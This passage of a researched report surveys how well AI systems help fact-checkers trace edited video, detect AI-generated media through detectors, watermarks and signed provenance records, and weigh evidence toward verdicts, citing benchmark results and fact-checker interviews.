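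On 60 of the videos, the model did no better with the actual frames than with written descriptions of them. With all the evidence, GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored 59 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52.

The models also had trouble recognising when they lacked evidence. The researchers had marked 59 claims as impossible to settle. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own evidence and gave a verdict in one step, it recognised three of them. A method that added evidence piece by piece, and answered "insufficient" if it never had enough for a verdict, recognised 23 but still gave confident verdicts on the other 36.

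Claims with video are harder for models than claims with pictures. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gains new claims every quarter, so that models cannot have learned the answers in training. Systems rate each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound), and the error is the squared difference from the correct rating. When the correct rating is −1 or +1, the opposite rating gives an error of 4, and a rating of 0, for "not enough information", gives an error of 1. The table gives the average error on claims from the first quarter of 2026 for models with web search.

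| Model | Claims with images | Claims with video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Rothermel and colleagues consider an average error of 0.1 acceptable, but no model's error was that low. All four models did worst on video, including the two Gemini models, which processed it directly. The other two received five frames and a transcript. The researchers left out videos longer than five minutes, but in a five-minute video, five frames is about one a minute, and a ten-second insertion could easily fall between them.

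### Which clips defeat the systems

Yu and colleagues' test most closely resembles the work of tracing an edited clip. Nine professional editors cut, reordered or combined real videos to tell a false story, and the researchers made other clips by adding AI-generated material. They kept a clip only if Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed to detect the deception just by watching it. That left 222 clips, each with three to five false points that a system had to identify.

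The system analyzes frames from the clip, predicts what the original might be and searches for it. It compares each promising video with the clip and searches again if it hasn't found enough. Six rounds of searching gave the best results, because later rounds brought in irrelevant videos. The table shows how GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, did on each kind of clip. A clip counts as fully explained only if the system found every false point in it.

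| What the editors did | False points found | Clips fully explained |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated or played down a real event | 99% | 87% |
| Gave real footage a false time, place or attribution | 88% | 84% |
| Joined unrelated videos into one story | 82% | 52% |
| Rearranged shots to change the mood | 74% | 52% |
| Left out a crucial part | 73% | 60% |
| Reordered events to reverse cause and effect | 55% | 36% |
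| Inserted an AI-generated scene | 17% | 8% |
| Added, removed or replaced an object | 14% | 4% |
| Replaced a face | 11% | 4% |

The system did well on footage with a false time or place, as a fact-checker would expect, since one earlier video can expose it. It did worse on clips with a missing part, and worse still on reordered ones. For these, the system has to find the original and also identify how the omission or reordering changes the meaning. It often stopped after finding the source. In other cases it compared the right two videos but reported a trivial difference, such as a changed subtitle or logo.

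Every model failed to detect AI-generated changes inside real footage. Models recognized that an inserted scene did not belong but classified it as real footage from elsewhere, and they often missed small changes to objects. Forgery detectors that examine single frames did not help with the collection as a whole. When Yu and colleagues averaged the detectors' scores over a clip, the detectors caught almost nothing. When the researchers used the score of the most suspicious frame instead, the two detectors flagged 55% and 78% of authentic videos.

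The task is difficult for people too. Three researchers with video-editing experience searched the web for 54 of the clips and fully explained 37% of them, while GPT-5.5 fully explained 43% of the whole set. The researchers did worst on clips combined from several sources, where the models did best, so a person and a system may catch different things. But the researchers were not professional fact-checkers, and choosing clips that had fooled GPT-5.5 on sight put that model at a disadvantage. Stronger models have appeared since Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, so systems can now do at least this well.

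Some models raised fairly few false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged three of 60 authentic videos, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged ten of them. Ordinary cuts in everyday clips and product reviews seemed to cause some of these errors.

### Grade

A system can transcribe a recording and find a quotation in it, if a person checks the result by listening to the passage and the minutes around it. This replaces hours of viewing. Checking takes longer when the system finds nothing, because a person has to try a second transcript or listen to the recordings most likely to contain the quotation before publishing that nobody found it.

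Tracing a clip gets the same grade when a fuller or earlier version is online. The system should supply the link and the matching time in both videos so that a person can play them together. If no other version exists, a person must ask the uploader for the original file. A person must also decide whether a cut changed the meaning. The systems tested in 2026 missed too many AI-altered details in real footage for a person to rely on them when they found nothing wrong.

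## Testing whether an image or recording was made by AI

A wholly generated picture or recording has no original to compare it with, so fact-checkers have to work out whether AI made it. Nearly one in three debunked claims involves AI-generated or AI-altered material, according to EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation.

Four kinds of evidence can help: faults that a person can see or hear, statistical traces that detectors can find, hidden watermarks, and signed records of origin. The generating software leaves faults and statistical traces by accident. Companies add watermarks and signed records on purpose, so finding one is much stronger evidence, but many AI-made files have neither.

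### Faults and statistical traces

Early image generators often drew extra fingers and gave skin a waxy texture. By mid-2024, an Indian fact-checker had told Warren and colleagues that newer generators had improved a lot on both. In video, the common signs are lips that don't match the words and teeth that change shape between frames. In audio, the speech may have an oddly even rhythm or no breathing sounds.

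A strange detail is only a reason for suspicion, and a file may be fake even if it has no faults. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a generated video of a news anchor discussing Ecuador's referendum. The video had intricate camera movements, consistent lighting and believable gestures.

Statistical detectors can pick up differences that people can't see. Developers train them on large collections of real and generated files, and the detector then gives each new file a score. One useful difference is in fine detail. The Indian science magazine Shaastra describes an analysis that breaks a picture into waves of different frequencies, with the high frequencies corresponding to detail. Generated pictures and videos have fewer high frequencies than camera footage.

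Compression removes fine detail, so a photograph that people have forwarded many times can resemble a generated one. Detectors can also learn the wrong difference between real and generated images during training. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a collection of millions of images. A detector could score well there by recognising those differences rather than signs of AI.

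A high score from an AI detector means that a file resembles the generated examples in the detector's training data. A low score may mean that the file is real, that a newer generator made it, or that copying has destroyed the traces of generation.

### Hidden watermarks

SynthID, a watermarking system developed by Google DeepMind, makes tiny changes to pixels or sound when an AI tool produces a file. People don't notice them, but matching software can find them. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, PPC Land reports, and OpenAI, Nvidia and the voice company ElevenLabs have adopted the system. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal.

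A detected watermark is strong evidence that one of the company's tools made or edited the file, but it may not show which part. Google's chatbot Gemini checks a video's sound and pictures separately. According to Google, it might report, for example, a watermark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the visuals. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* adds that detecting a watermark in one portion of a video doesn't mean the watermark runs through all of that portion.

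A witness might photograph a flood and brighten the picture with an AI editor. The edited copy may then carry an AI watermark even though the flood happened. Someone who wanted to discredit the photograph could add a watermark in the same way. The fact-checker needs an earlier copy to see what the editing changed.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a file wasn't made by AI. The file may come from a company that doesn't use the watermark, or from a model released before the company began marking its output. Google says that very simple pictures and small edits may not carry a detectable mark either. Copying can also destroy the mark. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's SynthID detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's tool failed to identify some of Meta's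 own images after they were cropped.

### Signed records of origin

Content Credentials are records attached to a file under an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, editing program or AI generator records how it made or changed the file, adds a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the file without adding a new signed entry, the code no longer matches and the record is invalid.

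OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, distinguishes trusted, valid, invalid and absent provenance records. A trusted record comes from a signer on a recognised list. The service reports "detected" only if OpenAI issued the record and the record lists an AI-generation step. A picture with another company's intact record of AI generation therefore gets "not detected", and the user has to read the issuer's name to understand why.

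An intact record shows who signed the file and what they declared about it. It can't show that the scene was real, because a camera that signs its pictures will also sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. It also can't show that the caption is true. A missing record is normal, because many cameras don't create one and records, like other metadata, are easily lost.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both watermarks and signed records because a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while a signed record can hold more information. The public can check images and, since July 2026, audio on OpenAI's website. The tool doesn't accept video, so some journalists upload screenshots from a clip.

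### What an alarm is worth

A detector's alarm is hard to interpret without knowing how common fakes are among the files it checks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real files. If it checks 1,000 files and 50 of them (5%) are fake, it will flag 45 of the fakes and 95 of the 950 real files. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, will be correct.

If *p* is the share of files that are fake, *s* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of real files it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table applies this formula to the same invented detector and 1,000 files.

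| Share of files that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real files flagged | Alarms that are right | Unflagged files that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 95% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |

The same tool is therefore much more useful to a fact-checker who tests only suspicious files than to a platform that scans every upload. EU DisinfoLab's figure of nearly one in three can't be used as *p*, because it covers claims that were already debunked. The share among all the files a fact-checker examines is probably lower.

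The share of fake files in a test also affects a detector's published accuracy. If 80% of the files are fake, a program that labels every file fake is right 80% of the time. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a test on political deepfakes from social media, includes such a program for comparison. The study found that detectors developed in universities and government were not effective enough on this material.

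### Tests on circulating material

Researchers often report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes in the test set. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Deepfake-Eval-2024, the most cited test of this kind, used material that circulated on social media in 2024. Compared with older benchmarks, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A drop of about half would leave a near-perfect detector no better than guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

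Part of that gap came from poor tuning. In earlier results, three open models scored between 61% and 69%, and the best commercial one scored 82%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised one of the open methods to 81% by choosing better training settings. That makes a good free tool plausible, but it doesn't show how well the model would detect output from later generators.

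For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 deepfake images with recent methods. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.6, and the lowest AUC was 0.5. Compressing the images as JPEGs or enhancing them could significantly worsen the detectors' performance.

Detectors had even more trouble with newer images in September 2026. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports a test of 12 published detectors on 10,000 images from the NTIRE 2026 benchmark, of which 3,610 were real. AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.62. Five detectors did better than chance, two did no better, and five did worse, tending to rate real images as more likely to be AI-made than the fake ones. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain this, because the detectors had largely matched their published results, where available, on an older test.

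When the detectors were set to wrongly flag at most 5% of real images, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. At those rates, about 54% of flagged images would be fake in a batch where 30% are fake, but only 12% in a batch where 5% are.

The video results are better but still far below laboratory scores. For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 50,000 clips, using 26 generation methods and collecting over 5,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. They kept the subtitles, stickers and filters users had added. Detectors that were about 99% accurate on FaceForensics++, a standard collection published in 2019, were only 68.2% accurate on real-world deepfakes. The eight detectors were published between 2016 and 2024, so the newest commercial tools may do better. Nvidia released one in the summer of 2026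 that doesn't rely on watermarks, but EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version.

Wojciak and anlen of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, report that audio was the most common type of AI manipulation in its 2025 cases and the hardest to analyse. Experts said that detectors were less accurate on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because the training data lacked them. Background noise and overlapping speech also lowered the detectors' confidence. However, two of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had noticed that fakes in languages other than English were cruder and easier to spot. Such fakes will probably become more convincing as voice generators improve.

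### Conflicting scores

Fact-checkers commonly run one file through several detectors. Five of the ten people Warren and colleagues interviewed compared tools or used other checks, such as looking for a better copy of a video. *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (Shaikh, 2025) reports that the Indian organisation Factly put a three-minute clip through several tools in June 2025. The clip appeared to show the actor Shah Rukh Khan promoting a "passive income" app.

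The tools' scores are hard to interpret. A Polish director asked Warren and colleagues, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" An Indian fact-checker who was about half sure that an item was AI-generated became more confident when a tool agreed with him. Becoming more confident is reasonable if the tool is reliable on such files, but a fact-checker who trusts a score only when it matches a hunch learns nothing from it.

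Agreement between detectors is stronger evidence when they make different mistakes. Suppose two of the hypothetical detectors described above check files of which 5% are fake. If their errors are independent and both raise an alarm, the chance that the file is fake is 81%. If they always make the same errors, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 32%. Detectors trained on the same public collections may well share many errors. When two equally good, independent detectors disagree, the chance that the file is fake returns to 5%, because fake and real files are equally likely to produce that disagreement.

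Detectors sometimes disagree because they test different things. In January 2026 the Indian organisation CyberPeace examined a clip of the politician Surinder Choudhary. It found the original interview, then ran the clip's sound through an audio detector, which indicated that the voice was partly AI-generated (CyberPeace's *Digitally Manipulated Video Misrepresents Surinder Choudhary’s Remarks on PM Modi*). A detector that examined only the pictures could have correctly labelled them genuine. Many video detectors examine only faces, so their scores for footage of an explosion mean very little.

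Fact-checkers also have to explain their results to readers. A Polish fact-checker preferred free tools because readers could repeat the test, but she disliked asking them to trust a black box. She wanted a tool to identify the exact second when the lip movements looked wrong, so she could show readers.

### Forensic specialists

When the tools fail or give conflicting results, some fact-checkers can send a file to specialists. Since March 2023, WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes cases from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders to experts in media forensics. According to WITNESS's *Reality Check*, the Force was still taking cases in March 2026, and WITNESS set up a Brazilian branch before the country's October 2026 elections.

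About a third of the cases in WITNESS (2026) involve people dismissing material as AI-made or saying that nobody can know. Showing that a recording is genuine is harder than finding a fault in a fake, because it takes deeper technical analysis and knowledge of the place and language. For example, a native Spanish speaker trained in linguistics helped confirm that a supposed recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales was genuine by analysing its speech rhythms and grammar.

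Specialists can also correct the software. In a Georgian court case against protesters, a tool flagged a video as AI because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it, which the experts recognised as ordinary editing. But they can't always give an answer. WITNESS found that some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the Force's cases it analysed. A low-resolution video that supposedly showed the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture at peace talks remained unresolved.

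India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit belongs to the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an association that includes fact-checking organisations. The public and fact-checkers can send it suspicious audio and video through a WhatsApp tipline, as MediaNews4U reported at its launch. A copy of the unit's *Who are we?* page saved in December 2025 still offered the tipline and named Meta as a supporter. The tipline's status in December 2026 is less certain, so fact-checkers should confirm that it still works before relying on it.

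The Unit also helps fact-checkers abroad. In June 2025 a Facebook page called Great Wall Golf Club posted what looked like a segment of a Slovenian television programme in which the actor Boris Cavazza praised a doctor's cream for joint pain. *Fake Video Misuses Identity and Image of Actor Boris Cavazza* (Primožič, 2025) describes how the Slovenian fact-checkers at Razkrinkavanje.si investigated it.

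They first traced four clips to their sources. The clip of the presenter came from an episode about youth violence, and the one of Cavazza came from a 2019 video of advice for children. The supposed courtroom fight had taken place in the Georgian parliament. The clip of the doctor came from a government podcast.

The Unit then analyzed the file with audio software, which found that 83% of the sound departed from natural human speech. This does not mean there was an 83% chance that the video was fake. The analysts also saw unnaturally dark areas in Cavazza's mouth, irregular teeth and repetitive hand movements by the presenter.

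Mladen Borovič, a lecturer at the University of Maribor, agreed that the video was a deepfake but found Cavazza's section very convincing, with lips, gestures and speech well aligned. He thought the doctor's section was the clearest sign of a fake, because the lips and voice did not match. Cavazza said he had never spoken the words. His denial and the original footage were strong evidence even without the software.

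### Grade

An automated system can check a file for a supported watermark or signed record without human help. Anyone can repeat the check on the same file, and a positive result reliably shows that the mark is there. A person must decide what the mark means for the claim being checked, including what AI changed and whether the change matters.

When a file carries no mark, a person must decide whether AI made it. A detector score alone gives a fact-checker nothing to inspect, so to check the score they have to verify the file in full, by tracing the footage, questioning the people shown or calling a specialist. Detectors can still help fact-checkers choose which files to examine first. A tool that reliably pointed to the faulty frame or second of sound would earn the middle grade, because a person could judge the fault directly.

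## Weighing the evidence and deciding on a verdict

By this stage a fact-checker may have a government dataset, an email from a press office, an economist's opinion and a video, and has to decide what they establish together. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed struggled to explain how they do this. A Polish director spoke of instinct, and an Indian fact-checker said that after almost six years he recognised misinformation quickly. When the researchers pressed them, they pointed to the evidence.

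### Comparing sources

Fact-checkers compare each source with the others. Suppose a mayor says that road deaths in her city have halved in two years. Police figures fell from 40 to 20, hospital figures fell from 52 to 39, and a newspaper reports the police figures. The newspaper only repeats the police, so it doesn't count as a third source. The police figures cover only deaths at the scene, which halved. The hospital's count is higher because it includes people who died up to 30 days after a crash, and this total fell by a quarter. The two sources therefore don't conflict. The verdict depends on which deaths the mayor meant, and the fact-checker can ask her.

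Many apparent conflicts between sources disappear once the fact-checker knows what each source counted. If two sources measured the same thing and still differ, the one closer to the original record usually deserves more weight. If neither is clearly better, the fact-checker has to report the disagreement.

Counting a shared origin once also matters when the sources are language models. In *JuryProbe* (2026), three models judged claims without a reference text. All three accepted that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez had received a 169-game suspension, though the reference gave 211. When given the reference, all three rejected the claim. Models learn from much the same text and can share its gaps, so agreement among three models may be little stronger evidence than one model's verdict.

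Fact-checkers also have to decide when to stop gathering evidence. One Polish fact-checker writes the summary as a list of arguments that must together justify the conclusion. If they don't, the team goes back to work on the article. This rule is practical because it shows which step still lacks evidence. Three of Warren and colleagues' interviewees had abandoned claims because the evidence they needed didn't exist, but the Polish fact-checker would publish an "unverifiable" verdict, since "the lack of information is also information".

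### Editors and colleagues

Few fact-checkers decide on a verdict alone. At the Polish fact-checker's organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article appears. He thinks this reduces the risk of bias because the members hold different views. An American journalist repeated her fact-check about seven times as drafts of one story changed.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how a PolitiFact reporter proposes a rating on a six-level scale from True to Pants on Fire. Three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating. They consider whether the statement has another reasonable reading and how PolitiFact has rated similar statements. At RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian organisation that closed in 2024, a researcher collected the evidence and an experienced fact-checker reviewed it.

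Review catches misread documents and gaps in the argument. It is less likely to catch an assumption that everyone in the newsroom shares.

### Ratings and written conclusions

*The Washington Post* used to rate false statements from one Pinocchio, for shading the facts, to four, for "whoppers". Snopes adds labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire, which describe the kind of falsehood rather than its degree. Full Fact and the Italian organisation Pagella Politica write a verdict of one or more sentences, so they can specify which part of a claim is wrong.

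Readers understand a label at once, but the Polish director said labels "make reality much simpler than it is". He would rather readers remembered a phrase such as "this claim is against most recent reports". He also warned that a loaded verb in a written verdict can sway readers. Poynter (2017) noted that readers may notice only the rating, and that editors' standards may drift over the years. Bill Adair, who devised PolitiFact's scale, agreed that ratings aren't perfect but defended their use.

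Most published fact-checks rate the claim false or misleading. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sorted 214,646 fact-checks from 2019 to 2024 by verdict. Of these, 76.3% rated the claim false or misleading, 4.3% rated it true or mostly true, and 19.4% gave a rating in between, such as "half true" or "missing context". Warren and colleagues' interviewees found that claims with some truth in them needed more research and longer explanations than plainly false ones.

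A single label can also combine several judgments. For their benchmark, Rothermel and colleagues separated these into four questions: whether the picture or recording is authentic, whether the claim presents it in its true context, whether the statement is true, and whether missing context creates a false impression. Scavino's clip of Biden would pass the first question and fail the last, but readers could not see that from the label "partly false".

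Some datasets lose even more information. According to Warren and colleagues, researchers often merge "mixture" and "unproven" into "not enough information". But a fact-checker who calls a claim a mixture usually has plenty of evidence, some for the claim and some against it, so a system trained on the merged labels learns to treat conflicting evidence as a lack of evidence.

### How often organisations agree

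Fact-checking organisations seldom check the same claim. In *FACTors*, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) collected 118,112 English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations and found only 2,977 claims that more than one organisation had checked. The number is approximate because they matched claims with software, without reviewing the matches by hand. They also summarise two smaller comparisons, by Lim in the United States and Lelo in Brazil. The table adds the two other main counts, from the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* and from Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*.

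| Study | What it compared | Shared claims | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute | Three US organisations on campaign advertisements, 2008 and 2012 | 150 | 95–100% |
| Lim | PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*, 2013–2016 | 77 | 64% |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 election | 142 | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | PolitiFact and Snopes, 2016–2022 | 749 | 70% |

Much of the spread comes from how agreement is defined. The American Press Institute counted similar conclusions as agreement, while Lee and colleagues' 70% counts only identical ratings. Lee and colleagues read all 228 cases in which the ratings differed. In 98, the two organisations used different rating scales. In 59, they had focused on different things. For example, Snopes rated as False a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022, while PolitiFact rated a similar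 claim Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had risen. In another 57, the two claims were not quite the same, and differences in timing explained nearly all the rest.

The one real contradiction remaining was over whether Ben Carson, a presidential candidate in 2016, said that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should face deportation and loss of citizenship. Penn State reports that Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact took it to mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False. More evidence about voter fraud would not have settled this, because the two disagreed about what the word meant.

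*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings by PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* of statements Donald Trump made as president. The *Post* had also checked 77.4% of the 513 statements that PolitiFact rated half true or worse. The two agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was false or misleading. But the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading, so the comparison was unlikely to find direct contradictions.

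Raw percentages can also overstate how consistent fact-checkers are, because most verdicts are "false". Two organisations that assigned ratings at random, in the proportions of the 214,646 fact-checks, would agree on about 62% of claims (0.763² + 0.194² + 0.043²). The mix of ratings differs between studies, so 62% is not the chance level for any row of the table, but it makes agreement of 64% or 70% less impressive. The less clear-cut claims on which Lim found lower agreement were those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False", according to the Social Science Research Council.

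Experts who apply the same instructions disagree too. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts mark claims in AI-written news as true or false, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.39 on the same scale as kappa. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and the experts could reasonably disagree about how many states count as "most". Fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that a model had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the model was right or the claim was ambiguous.

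*DeepFact* (2026) describes a similar result for SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Its verification software disagreed with the official answer on 29 of 188 claims. For 12 of these, the abstract supplied as evidence did not support the official answer. Experts judged the other 17 blind. They could not settle seven, and they sided with the software on four of the remaining ten. So an automated system that contradicts a reference verdict may be right, particularly on a borderline claim.

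### When a system has enough evidence

To reach a verdict, a system has to judge whether it has enough evidence, deal with evidence on both sides and identify anything missing. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise*, traced these steps for 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two FEVER datasets. Their system retrieved up to eight passages, prompted a small open model with 9 billion parameters for a verdict, and applied fixed rules to that verdict. One rule accepted "refuted" only if the model had marked at least one passage as refuting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more.

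One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The system found the sentence that says the holiday honours them, which was all the evidence it needed. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the sentence refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules then changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

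In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues let the system search only a small collection that contained the annotators' evidence. It answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model declined to decide, and in the other 18 the rules overturned a definite verdict. On AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points. Both problems also appeared when ten models from eight families judged identical passages, so the use of a small model doesn't fully explain them.

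In this test, more elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving results. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the system had to search full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, and the elaborate methods did not recover the loss.

One of those methods prompts the model to identify the missing fact, then searches for it. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate it with the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. If the system already has evidence that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, the missing fact is which country Alder is in. In a later run, this method gained one to four points. If the search fails, a person can ask an expert about the missing fact.

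Evidence on both sides of a claim needs similar treatment. In the mayor's case, "conflicting evidence" would be a poor verdict because the two counts measured different things. Automated systems have done very badly on "conflicting evidence" verdicts in competitions, and the label alone doesn't let a fact-checker tell a real dispute from a difference in definitions.

### A trained judge of sufficiency

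*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a separate program can decide when an agent should stop searching. It uses 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. A typical claim is that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. The database determines whether each claim counts as supported or refuted, but a system may also answer "uncertain".

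The ProClaim agent searches for papers and extracts relevant facts from them. It stores each fact outside the model's working text, along with its source and whether it supports the claim. A judge scores the whole record from 0 to 1, and the agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. The trained judge is a very small neural network whose inputs include how closely the papers match the claim and whether they support or contradict it. It learned from a different set of 279 scientific claims.

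The table compares ways of deciding when to stop, using 200 of the claims, 40 from each database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the verdicts in every row.

| What decided when to stop | Correct verdicts | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 77% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 15% |
| A random score | 70% | 17% |
| Agent alone, with a signal always to continue | 69% | 17% |
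| Qwen3.5-9B | 68% | 20% |
| Agent told to use all four rounds | 65% | 19% |

The trained judge clearly beat a fixed number of rounds, the comparison Ai and colleagues emphasise, but so did the random score, which makes a fixed number of rounds a weak baseline. The trained judge beat the random score by seven points and did about as well as Sonnet. Its main advantage is that it is much cheaper to run than a large model.

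How the agent stored its evidence mattered more. When the same model read the extracted facts once, it judged 77% of claims correctly, compared with 65% when it read the abstracts of the same papers and 70% when it read their full text where available. In another test, the model read five abstracts from a simple search and called too many claims refuted, because it treated a lack of support as a refutation. Fact-checkers avoid this mistake by asking what the claimant relied on.

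Every claim in the test had a definite answer, so "uncertain" always counted as a failure. The test therefore can't show whether the judge recognises claims that nobody can settle. Fact-checkers regularly meet such claims, and a judge that pushes the agent to give a definite verdict on them would do harm.

### Right verdicts and good reasons

A system can also reach the right verdict for reasons that a fact-checker could not publish. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) examined 84 false health claims that cite real studies. Reviewers at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had explained how each claim misrepresented its study. The researchers gave each model every claim with the study it cited, and asked for a verdict and an explanation.

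They then broke the explanations into chains. Each chain goes from what the study did and found, to why this does not support the claim, to the error in reasoning, such as a hasty generalisation. A model's chain matched the expert's if it named the same error and its steps had a similar meaning. The table shows results for models given the full study and detailed instructions, except in the first column of figures, where they had no evidence.

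| Model | Called false, no evidence | Called false, with study | Called true, with study | Right verdict and expert's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 75% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 73% | 24% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 45% | 39% | 8% |

All three models did worse when they had the study, and their instructions also affected the results. GPT-5 called only 33% of the claims false when it had the study and a short prompt. A claim that cites a real study can look well supported to a reader who misses the same flaw the claimant missed. The models may also have seen the Health Feedback reviews in training. Because every claim was false, a model that distrusts all health claims would score well on this test.

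The models' reasoning was often good even when it differed from the expert's. Ghafoor and colleagues checked whether the study supported each unmatched chain, and whether the chain was relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. For each model, 80% to 87% of chains either matched the expert's or passed these checks. These figures are probably too high, because the three models judged relevance and sufficiency, including for their own chains, and one of the researchers, who knew which model had written each chain, rechecked chains that had failed the check against the study.

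Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, separated verdicts from evidence more directly, using 1,752 biomedical claims. Older classifiers, which output only a label, gave the best verdicts, scoring up to 56 out of 100. The best language model that also wrote out its evidence scored 48. When the classifiers received the reference evidence, their average score rose from 55 to 69, but with abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research, it fell to 39. The abstracts often covered the right subject without addressing the claim. They improved verdicts on claims about particular studies but worsened them on public health claims.

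Two biotechnology students then rated 100 of the written answers. Where they agreed, they judged the verdict correct in 13 of 69 cases and the evidence at least partly supported in 11 of 56. These figures are far below the automated scores, but the students agreed only modestly, so the figures give only a rough idea of the error rate. The systems were also weaker than the best models of 2026. Still, a fact-checker who saw only the labels could not have told which answers had sound evidence.

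### What fact-checkers need to see

The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted a system to explain its work the way they explain their own. One American journalist tried a tool whose makers explained it in a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not use. She would have understood a note saying that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months for certain keywords. Readers need the same detail, because fact-checkers want them to be able to repeat every step.

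The table compares these needs with what a language model agent with web access can supply in 2026.

| What fact-checkers need | What a current agent can show | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Terms searched | A log of every query | Searches it should have tried |
| Sources checked | Every page it opened | Why it rejected some pages |
| Passage relied on | A quotation and a link | Whether the passage addresses this exact claim |
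| Reasoning | A written explanation | Assurance that the explanation matches the verdict |
| Uncertainty | A percentage or a cautious phrase | The weak source or absent record behind the doubt |

The first three now depend mostly on design, since the software already has the information. ProClaim's record, which ties each fact to a paper, comes close to what the interviewees described. Many products still show only a finished answer with a few links, so a fact-checker can't tell what the system looked at and discarded.

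Reasoning is harder because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, as the Labor Day case shows. Interviewees disagreed about how much this matters. Some would accept a simplified explanation that they could pass on to readers, while the American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". A checkable argument partly avoids the problem, because an editor can accept the verdict if the quoted passages justify it, however the model reached it.

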